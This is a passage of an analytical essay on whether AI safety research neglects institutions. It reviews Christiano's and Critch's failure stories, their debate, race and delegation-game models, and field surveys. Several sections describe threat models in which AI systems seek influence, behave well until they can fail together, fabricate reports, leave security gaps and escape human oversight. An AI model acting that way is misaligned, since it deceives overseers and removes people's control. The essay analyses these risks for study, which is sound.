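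The evidence on who joined the field is mostly anecdotal. A computer science student told Taillandier that the arguments for AI safety had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He was persuaded to work on it anyway by population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value people who don't yet exist. A computer science professor stayed out of the field because he expected to lose his funding and be unable to support his students. People who did join typically had a technical degree and a moral argument for using it on AI, but they wouldn't have learned from either how a company or a ministry makes decisions.

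### Has anyone measured the shortage?

No one seems to have counted how many AI safety papers use sociological methods such as interviews, fieldwork or institutional history. Critics rely instead on studies of related questions, some of which are much better evidence about method than others.

The most direct study of the research community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography (close observation of a group's practices) by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. According to Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they did the research, they examined how the community forms and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group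 with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also describe close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, all of which could lead to an intellectual monoculture.

Ahmed and colleagues also assert, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that the community's proposals have converged on a narrow set of technical solutions and do not engage with work outside its disciplinary boundaries. An ethnography is well suited to showing how this could happen. A student who takes career advice from the community, reads its forums and enters its competitions will learn early which questions the community respects. But ethnography doesn't measure how many papers cross those boundaries, and a claim about a whole literature needs some kind of count.

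Roytburg and Miller did count, though they were counting something else. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability and present-day harms. A language model then removed irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers:

| Keywords matched | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
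|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 1,233 |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 1,003 |
| Both | 609 | 2,328 |

The researchers then linked authors who had written together and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined two people in the same category. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other through at most five links, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the two groups are less connected than chance would predict.

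The headline figure exaggerates the divide, however. Just over half of authors with at least two papers had used both kinds of keyword, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the co-author network rather than the divide.

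Even a perfect measurement of this gap would not measure the use of sociology. A paper that tests whether a loan algorithm rejects more women counts as ethics even if it uses only statistics, while a safety paper based on interviews with engineers might match only safety keywords. The study also leaves out journals, where many sociologists publish, as well as forum posts and everything from before 2020, when the field's habits formed. It still has some relevance because AI ethics draws on critical theory and on science and technology studies, the social study of how people make science and technology. Safety researchers seldom write with ethics researchers, so they miss one of the most likely ways to pick up sociological ideas.

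The review of value-alignment papers by Smart and colleagues comes closest to measuring which methods papers use. They started with 576 papers and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Among other things, they checked whether each paper described values in a "thin" or a "thick" way. A thin description treats a value as something to calculate with, such as a score for helpfulness. A thick description, a term they take from anthropology, places a value in the life of the people who hold it. For example, a thick account of honesty in a hospital would cover who tells a patient bad news, and what happens to a nurse who does it before the doctor. They classed 66 percent of the papers as thin and 3 percent, about three papers, as thick. They also found that 79 percent never defined or described what they meant by values, and that 82 percent used preferences as a substitute.

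These numbers vary in reliability. At least two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed only 53 percent of the time on whether its descriptions were thick or thin. Some agreement happens by luck, especially when one answer is much more common, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.24 for thick or thin descriptions and only 0.03 for whether a paper treated values as individual or collective, which is the most important question for the claim that alignment research ignores society. The readers agreed more often on utility maximization, at 84 percent with a kappa of 0.37.

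The sample would also miss most work on institutions. A paper about how competition affects AI companies would have little reason to cite the works on human feedback from which the search began, and even if it did, the review would probably exclude it for not treating values as central. The review also does not independently confirm the ethnography, because Ahmed co-wrote both. To settle the matter, researchers could draw a random sample of safety papers and forum posts and ask readers to record the method of each, which would be tedious but not especially difficult.

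### What the field wanted from social scientists

Some alignment researchers did ask social scientists for help. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. People in the field still cite it as an invitation to social scientists in general, but Irving and Askell had a narrower request in mind than the title suggests.

Irving and Askell were interested in a training method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The traveller didn't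 need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each system had a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in a debate is to give true and useful answers.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. A careful judge could reach conclusions she would never have reached alone, but a prejudiced one might reward whichever system confirmed her prejudice. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition. They wanted social scientists to find out how good real people are at judging. AI systems in 2019 could not argue well enough for a realistic test, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would take the place of the AI debaters.

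The social science here is mostly the psychology of individuals. Irving and Askell name experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as adjacent fields. They don't mention sociology or anthropology. They say they will focus mainly on an individual's values because the problem is already hard for one person, though they add that groups matter too. Social norms come up once, in a discussion of a trust game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell note that the right amount may differ between communities, and that asking people what a player should return may reveal it better than asking what most players do return.

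A sociologist would probably have asked who employs the judge and what happens to her if her verdicts keep delaying a product. Leaving out these questions matters most for Irving and Askell's views on disagreement. They suggest that when people disagree about a potentially catastrophic decision, an AI system can usually wait while humans deliberate further, because inaction is hopefully safe. That is reasonable if nobody loses anything by waiting. But a company that expects a rival to launch first loses a great deal, and experiments on the judge's reasoning would not detect that pressure.

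Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers to run the experiments. There were never many such jobs. A few years later, a computational cognitive scientist who fitted the description almost perfectly estimated that the whole field offered zero to two a year, and that it needed programmers who had run large experiments. She advised social scientists without those skills to consider AI policy, support work or recruiting for the field.

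### How many people work on governance?

The number of people who went into policy is the best evidence against the claim that the field ignored institutions. In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an updated count from September 2025, the figures were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The non-technical share had grown from a quarter to 44 percent in three years. The updated count lists every organization by category, so readers can add up the staff in each.

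| Type of work, 2025 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| **Technical, total** | **620** |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 |
| All other technical research | 591 |
| **Non-technical, total** | **489** |
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and monitoring | 26 |

Only eight people in this count work at organizations devoted to agent foundations. MIRI, which did more than anyone to establish that kind of research, is now listed as an advocacy organization with five staff, not as an active technical group. Competition from a large body of decision theorists is therefore not what keeps sociology out of AI safety today.

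The figures are rough. The person who compiled them searched the web with an AI research tool, then estimated how many people at each organization worked on safety. A researcher at CHAI replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The list also omits many Chinese groups, and people at universities and companies who work on safety but don't call it that. There doesn't appear to be a newer count of staff, but the total has probably risen, since research fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026.

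Working in governance is also different from doing sociological research. The European AI Office, the largest employer on the non-technical list with 50 staff, administers a law. Others run campaigns or advise ministers. They all deal with institutions, but mostly to change or operate them, and someone can draft a good reporting rule without a theory of why companies conceal problems. The count lists 161 people in non-technical research without separating lawyers, economists and ethnographers. Some of the groups most likely to do sociological work, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, are listed under governance instead, and many people would class both as AI ethics.

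Still, some governance researchers were explaining AI risks in terms of institutions well before this growth. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their argument about structural risk in 2019, the same year Irving and Askell called for experiments on human judges.

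## Can a failure with no culprit be described in the language of agents?

Some technical alignment researchers were also writing about slow institutional failure in 2019. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback, described two ways AI might go wrong. He thought failure would probably not match the familiar picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

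One of Christiano's stories is about measurement. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to do far more for goals people can measure than for those they can't. Many institutions already favour measurable goals. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes, but also by discouraging people from reporting them.

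As companies, police forces and legislatures hand over more work to such systems, Christiano expects the measures to stop matching what people wanted. In his scenario, profits come mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints about the police fall because the police suppress them. People notice and correct the measures for a while, but eventually that job becomes too complicated, so they automate it as well and give it its own measurable goal. Any country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while. The failure is diffuse because voters wanted safe streets, shareholders wanted returns, and nobody wanted a society that humans could no longer steer.

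Agents matter more in the other story. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems would behave well until a war or a cyberattack makes recovery impossible, and then many of them would fail together. Christiano writes that the danger exists whether the influence-seeking happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. His examples of things that tend to expand include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

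Both stories assume that researchers have failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its principal wants. Institutions spread and hide the damage, but the original fault is in the machines' goals. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the machines to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated all the work to them, there is no other way to get it done, and nearly all the workers in the world, who are now machines, would oppose people taking it back.

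### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch focuses on institutions and describes several ways that humanity might die out without any single person or machine being the cause. All of them involve a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch's simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because whoever is in front chooses the route, and the person in front may change. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. He suspects that some dangers from AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not prevent them, and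 might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

In the main story, the Production Web, software companies build assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another ever faster, until together they can make almost anything without outside help. They replace nearly all their staff. Customers get so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

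Critch then retells the story with different agents in the main roles.

| Version | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first, and companies abandon banks for digital currencies |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first, and managers later |
| 1c | Banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules prosper and the others relax theirs or fall behind |
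| 1d | Automated organizations with no managers broker deals, and within about a year they are building free houses for much of humanity |

Critch describes a scenario in which two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to answer an attack with annihilation. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another a human official follows public instructions to retaliate. When a system malfunctions, everybody dies in both versions. The human official makes no difference because the instructions already determine what the official will do.

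### Two explanations of one ending

Critch compares two ways of explaining the Production Web. In the agent-focused account, many agents together destroyed humanity, and each played a significant part but none was mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to produce created processes that excluded people from control and eventually drove them extinct. He considers the accounts compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. But the agent-focused account suggests giving every system a strong preference against pushing people aside, while the agent-agnostic one suggests reducing the competitive pressure or helping companies cooperate.

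Critch argues that a process this robust probably contains a *control loop*, something that corrects departures from its course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. In the Production Web, competition makes these corrections. A company that keeps its slower human managers loses business to companies that don't, so the economy moves towards automation regardless of which jobs are automated first. Someone who identified the loop could predict this result without knowing which company would take which step.

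Critch had recently come across the sociological concept of a *field*, which he describes as a social arena where the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what agents want and do. He writes that mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. The term "mechanisms" comes from *mechanism design*, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. He doesn't develop these borrowed ideas much. A sociologist who studied an industry as a field would usually ask who wrote its rules and which companies benefit from keeping them. The companies in the Production Web are nearly interchangeable, so there is little to say about either question.

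The retellings also don't show that the process is robust. List and Spiekermann's condition for citing a social cause was that it should have the same effect under many different arrangements of individuals. Critch describes four arrangements, but he chose the outcome of each. One reader objected that he assumes businesses always make the most efficient change available, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. Another asked him to pick one process and show evidence that it exists. Historical examples of a few industries in which competition removed the same safeguard, regardless of who ran the companies, would have supported the idea better than another retelling.

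### Which decision went wrong?

Christiano replied in the discussion below the post. He agreed that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but he didn't see why they would stop benefiting their owners. He argued that a chief executive aligned with its shareholders would automate as fast as its rivals and join the same network of trades. It would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and they presumably want to stay alive. So he asked what such an executive decides at the point when its company stops benefiting people.

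He could think of two answers. Perhaps the aligned executives had handed over to unaligned successors, in which case the story is about ordinary misalignment. Or perhaps they wanted to help people but had to give up more and more of that goal to survive. In that case, he wanted to know exactly what they were trading away, and why they couldn't gather resources just as quickly while letting shareholders decide how to use them. The ending also puzzled him, because the machines still get their factories and electricity, and an aligned machine should put just as much effort into securing food and oxygen.

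Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the systems were misaligned in the usual sense, because they didn't serve their own users' goals. She accepted that a world with many AI systems raises extra problems. Aligned systems with different users might together produce a result worse for all those users, and they might have to compete with unaligned systems already in use. But she thought people who had solved *single-single alignment*, in which one AI system does what its one principal wants, could ask their systems to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same. She found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough, but wanted more research on this.

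Critch asked Kosoy how she knew that the systems were misaligned, and whether she had found a decision that went against a user or had reasoned backwards from the bad outcome. Reasoning backwards would be a mistake, because the $10,000 bank would still fail if each depositor sent a perfectly aligned AI agent to queue for them.

Christiano's objection doesn't depend on that mistake. He argued that each system in the story could do much better for its principal, and is aware of this, but doesn't care. In game theory terms, he was denying that the ending is an equilibrium like a bank run. As Christiano understood the Production Web, any company could start using its wealth to benefit its shareholders, and they would be better off even if no other company did the same.

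### Why boards might stop checking

Critch first replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 would still be 1. The arithmetic is right, but it implies danger only if a single bad decision is enough to ruin everything. If a company's AI gets 99.99 percent of a million decisions right, it makes about 100 bad ones, and plenty of companies have survived more than that.

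His account of the boards is more convincing. At first an automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rival companies. He called this a bargaining failure and admitted he should have used that term more often in the stories.

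A small example shows that this failure can be described in the language of agents. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 million. If both keep their check-ins or both drop them, each gets $50 million. If only one drops them, it gets $80 million and its rival gets $20 million. Each company that drops its check-ins also causes $20 million of lasting harm to each board, including its own. The first board's results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

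| First board's choice | If the rival keeps check-ins | If the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep check-ins | 50 | 0 |
| Drop check-ins | 60 | 10 |

Each board gains $10 million by dropping its check-ins, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up with $10 million each instead of $50 million. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Critch mentions as a comparison. The automated executives follow their instructions, the boards choose rationally, and nobody intends the loss.

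Christiano could still ask where the $20 million of harm comes from. If it arises because an unchecked executive drifts away from what its board wants, he would call that executive misaligned. He said that keeping someone satisfied with each decision while moving ever further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. A better-aligned executive would act the same with or without the meetings, so the harm would fall to zero, and each board would still make $50 million with fewer meetings.

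Alignment would not help if the harm came from the instructions themselves. Suppose dropping the check-ins lets both companies pump more groundwater, and both boards suffer when the wells run dry. Each executive would then cause the harm by doing what its board had asked. This is the kind of case Kosoy accepted, in which aligned systems produce a result that is bad for all their users. Preventing it takes an agreement or a regulator.

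Some of the dispute is therefore about words. Critch was willing to call the executive slightly misaligned, or highly aligned given the competition it faced, whereas Christiano thought it plainly misaligned. One commenter suggested they were imagining different check-ins. The system is probably close to what the board wants if a few people can correct it in a couple of days, but it was never close if correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it.

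Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what companies will accept. Critch expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to serve their own competitive interests, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone. Christiano replied that trillion-dollar companies in the Production Web are trying and failing to make their systems do what the companies want. He added that many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seemed to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not produce enough alignment.

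Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had drafted some months earlier, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, machines look for plans that people will approve of in hindsight. Factories fabricate earnings reports, and the machines that build security sensors leave gaps for attackers who will keep up the appearance of safety. People lose control while everything looks good. Christiano stressed that every machine in the story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interact.

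Rohin Shah compared the two stories for a newsletter and found them very similar, although one author had described a failure of institutions and the other a failure of machines. He thought that each story became plausible through a combination of misaligned machines and people who failed to coordinate, and that fixing either problem would make the story much less likely. Critch agreed.

### How much does it cost to keep human values?

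The more substantial disagreement is quantitative. Critch worried that organizations with no plan except to acquire more resources would outcompete organizations that care about other things, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought this would happen so slowly that it hardly mattered.

Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends something on human welfare and grows a little more slowly.

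| Growth of the slower group | Relative size after a century | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 percent | 1.1 to 1 | 48 percent |
| 9 percent | 2.5 to 1 | 29 percent |
| 5 percent | 105 to 1 | 1 percent |

A growth gap of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters, even over a century. With a gap of a full point, the slower group loses much of its influence, although it is still about 5,500 times richer than when it started. A gap of five points leaves it with almost none. Faster growth would speed this up. If one group doubled every year and the other grew by 90 percent, the ratio would reach 2.5 to 1 in about 18 years.

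Christiano's own estimate was that if the average owner saves 99 percent and he saves 95 percent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, his share falls by only about a third.) He thought that keeping everybody safe and comfortable would take very little of such an economy. He added that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

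Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when several powers are racing. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture comes to care more about efficiency, so gradually that the leaders of the two cultures never meet to discuss it. That culture pulls ahead, and the other lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The machines all do what their owners want, but the owners care less and less about preserving humanity.

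Christiano asked why the efficient subculture should win, given that people who care about human welfare can also invest. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might find it easier to coordinate. The parts of each society that maximize production might therefore cooperate across borders better than the societies themselves. Christiano asked for an example. If American manufacturers shared their methods freely with Chinese ones, they would lose money to American manufacturers that charged for them, so competition would select against the cooperation that Critch's argument needed. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when it benefited both. That can happen, but it doesn't explain why companies would be better at such deals than governments. Critch then said he planned to collect the confusions into a new post, which left the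 question open.

The growth figures don't settle the question, because they measure only the growth lost by spending money on people. Supervising machines may put a company at a much greater disadvantage. If rival companies close deals in seconds, a company that waits two days for its board could lose nearly every contract, which is far worse than growing a point more slowly. Christiano could reply that an aligned executive doesn't need to wait. The disadvantage of keeping human values therefore depends largely on how well alignment works without supervision, and neither of them had evidence about that for the kind of machines they were imagining.

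Christiano's argument also relies on an institution. A group that has shrunk to 29 percent of the economy is still rich, but only if whoever holds the other 71 percent can't take what it owns. He recognized this and named war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, explained why he expected governments to step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war. If AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, they could bargain with one another and force companies to slow down.

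A commenter replied with a version of Critch's war story in which the AI advisers are honest but bad at strategy. Leaders trust them because they are good at many other things, so when they recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders follow the advice and war starts. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such incompetent systems irreversible control over weapons. Critch estimated a 10 percent or greater chance that a race to the bottom between cultures will end in human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power. He didn't derive either number from a model.

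Christiano is right only if aligned systems stick to their principals' wishes without constant checking and people who slowly fall behind can keep their property. Critch's view requires either that alignment remains so imperfect that safety requires expensive supervision, or that the harm comes from things even well-aligned systems would do. In both cases, boards and governments must also fail to reach an agreement, even though they can see the danger and have very capable advisers.

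### Is it fair to ask for a decision?

Asking what an aligned executive would decide is much like Elster's question to Marxists about why any capitalist would turn away a profitable worker. Christiano found that "competitive pressure" didn't explain why companies would stop benefiting their shareholders. Critch made his best argument, about boards and check-ins, in reply to that question. The original post described what companies and countries gained by automating, but not the decisions that would lead an aligned company to stop benefiting its owners.

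A structural explanation doesn't always need a decision, however. Suppose every board keeps its human managers, except at a few new companies that never had any. If the old companies go bankrupt one by one, the economy becomes fully automated although no board chose to automate. The cause is the difference in survival rates between the two kinds of company, which we would miss if we asked only what the executives decided. One commenter explained "agent-agnostic" along these lines, saying that to understand such a failure, one should ask whether the market has monopolies, regulators and unions before asking what a particular company did.

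Christiano did not rule out such answers in advance. His savings calculation is itself a structural explanation, because it uses growth rates to predict who will own the world, without reference to anyone's decisions. He rejected Critch's process because he thought the numbers were too small, which is a good reason to reject a structural explanation.

Christiano asks whether companies fail their own principals, which narrows the discussion in a different way. In the off-switch example, a board approved a project that paid the board and harmed the public, and its machine obeyed. Such a company passes Christiano's test. When Critch said that many people feel used by their employers, Christiano replied that this showed the economy serving some people better than others. He called this an important complaint but couldn't see how it related to companies failing their shareholders. He was probably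 right about Critch's argument as it stood. But a sociologist would regard the distribution of power as part of the explanation, since a future in which shareholders prosper while everyone else loses any say would be a failure for most of humanity.

Even the shareholder is less simple than the exchange assumed. Another participant pointed out that companies generally try to maximize the value of their shares, which can be bad for the people who own them. Someone may own shares in a factory that pollutes her town, or in two companies that are trying to destroy each other. An AI that raised the share price would serve the role of shareholder, which the law and the stock market created, but it might leave the person in that role worse off. A modeller can include her health and the rest of her portfolio in her utility function, but would still need some knowledge of corporate law and finance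 to see why the company ignores both.

### Which researchers were missing?

Critics of alignment research say its habit of formal modeling led it to overlook institutions, whereas Critch worried that too few people were studying these risks at the level of how to build AI. He wrote that mostly researchers in the humanities and social sciences were discovering the risks and drawing attention to them. In his view, almost no one thought technically about both existential risk and group processes. He wanted more safety researchers to learn from work on multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems are trained together. He also endorsed learning from studies of organizations that run dangerous technology reliably, but he did not ask for more fieldwork or interviews.

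Critch's list of earlier successes only partly fits this diagnosis. It includes Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk and the sociologist Charles Perrow on accidents in tightly connected systems. But it also includes a model of AI companies racing one another, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about an economy that no longer needs people, and *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about how societies get stuck with bad arrangements. One reader said the list showed that people in the safety community did think about such processes. Critch conceded the point and said he should have asked for more communication between the community and outside researchers.

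The post reached other alignment researchers. LessWrong's moderators selected it for wider attention, and one reader made everyone he mentored study it. Another called it a distraction because he thought the biggest problems did concern agency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute had spent years on the theory of ideal reasoners, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria*.

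## Can models and experiments with many agents capture institutional failure?

Critch wanted more safety researchers to do technical research on groups of AI systems. A few had been doing so since at least 2013, and by 2026 researchers were running experiments on whole organizations of AI agents. How much of an institutional failure can such research represent?

### Two loyal machines

The table restates, with smaller numbers, the dilemma Critch's boards faced over human check-ins. It covers two companies whose AI systems have exactly the same goals as their boards, and lists the first board's result before the second's.

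| | Second company keeps check-ins | Second company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First company drops them** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both systems drop the check-ins, since that gains their own board 1 whatever the rival does, and each board gets 1 instead of 3. (As in the groundwater example, the harm comes from things that even well-aligned companies would do.)

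With these payoffs, repeated play or a fine might prevent this. Suppose the companies face the same choice repeatedly, and each threatens to drop its check-ins for good if the other does. A company that drops them gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it has no reason to drop them if the chance of another round is at least one in three. A regulator could get the same result in a single round with any fine above 1, or above 4 if it catches only one offender in four.

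The threat works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing and expect to compete with them again. It fails if whoever wins this round wins for good, because there would be no later round in which to carry it out.

### A race with no second round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of that kind, in which the first true AI is so powerful that every team has a reason to hurry. Shulman later expected governments to step in against anything like the Production Web.

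The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards another team's success as no better than a disaster.

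Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than seeing a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

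s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning all its precautions as the best possible team gains from its skill over the worst. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
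|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes extra risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

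Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish their scores on many of the same tests, so they presumably know far more about one another's capabilities. The model only covers knowledge of capabilities, so it isn't an argument against making companies disclose their precautions.

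Armstrong and colleagues' model describes a diffuse failure with structural causes. No team wants a disaster, and each takes the precautions that suit it best. The risk depends on the number of teams, their enmity and the reward for cutting corners, not on which teams take part. But the researchers choose the level of enmity themselves. They suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams, although no team in the model can do any of these things. The model also leaves out everyone who isn't racing, so a disaster harms only the teams.

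### Loyalty and cooperation as separate quantities

In the race, each team acts for itself. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) adds principals, so that each machine acts for one person and interacts with the other machines. The model is meant to separate *control* failures, in which a machine doesn't do what its principal wants, from *cooperation* failures, in which the machines work badly together.

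Their example has two self-driving cars. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the coast road is worth 2, but each car loses 3 if both take the motorway, or 2 if both take the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the coast road, they would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4. If a passenger would have preferred the coast road for its view, their car's choice of the motorway is also a control failure.

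Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on scales from 0 to 1:

- how closely a machine's preferences match its principal's
- how well a machine pursues its own preferences, given what the others do
- how closely the machines' preferences match one another
- how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best available outcome the machines manage to close

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. Perfect single-single alignment therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the check-in game, both machines score 1 for loyalty and 1 for competence, yet they lose 2 out of a range of 4. If the payoffs were 3.99 when both keep the check-ins and 0.01 when both drop them, with the 4 and the 0 unchanged, they would lose 99.5 percent of the range. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the loss can come arbitrarily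 close to 100 percent.

Kosoy could accept all of this, because the proof shows only that loyalty doesn't logically imply cooperation. She argued that well-aligned systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative, which is a prediction about what capable machines would do.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' losses. The limit rises with the machines' disloyalty, individual mistakes and failure to cooperate, with a correction for how much weight the machines give each principal. For any error rate, however low, there is a game in which mistakes at that rate can take everyone from the best result to nearly the worst. In computer tests with randomly generated games, the principals did better on average as each of the four measures rose.

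Sourbut and colleagues say their measure of cooperation applies whether the machines cooperate through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. This makes the theorem very general, but it also reduces a whole institution to a single number. A treaty, a regulator and a cartel could all score 0.8, even though the cartel would achieve that score by overcharging people who have no machine representing them in the game.

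Power does enter in one place, the weight given to each principal's preferences. Even machines that are loyal, competent and fully cooperative guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. If the two cars cooperate by maximizing the sum of their scores, and one manufacturer writes its passenger's preferences in numbers ten times as large, that passenger always gets the empty motorway. The mathematics shows why the scale matters, but researchers still have to find out who sets it.

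LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economics of principals and agents to distinguish three sources of misalignment: badly specified objectives, unequal information, and disagreement about whose interests count. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system are the least able to get it corrected. If a police force got exactly what it wanted from such a system, the outcome would count as a complete success in a delegation game where the force is the only principal.

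### Segregation that nobody wanted

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a bad collective result can arise even when people reason much less about what others will do than game theorists usually assume. He published *Dynamic Models of Segregation* in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1971. A small street can illustrate one of its ideas.

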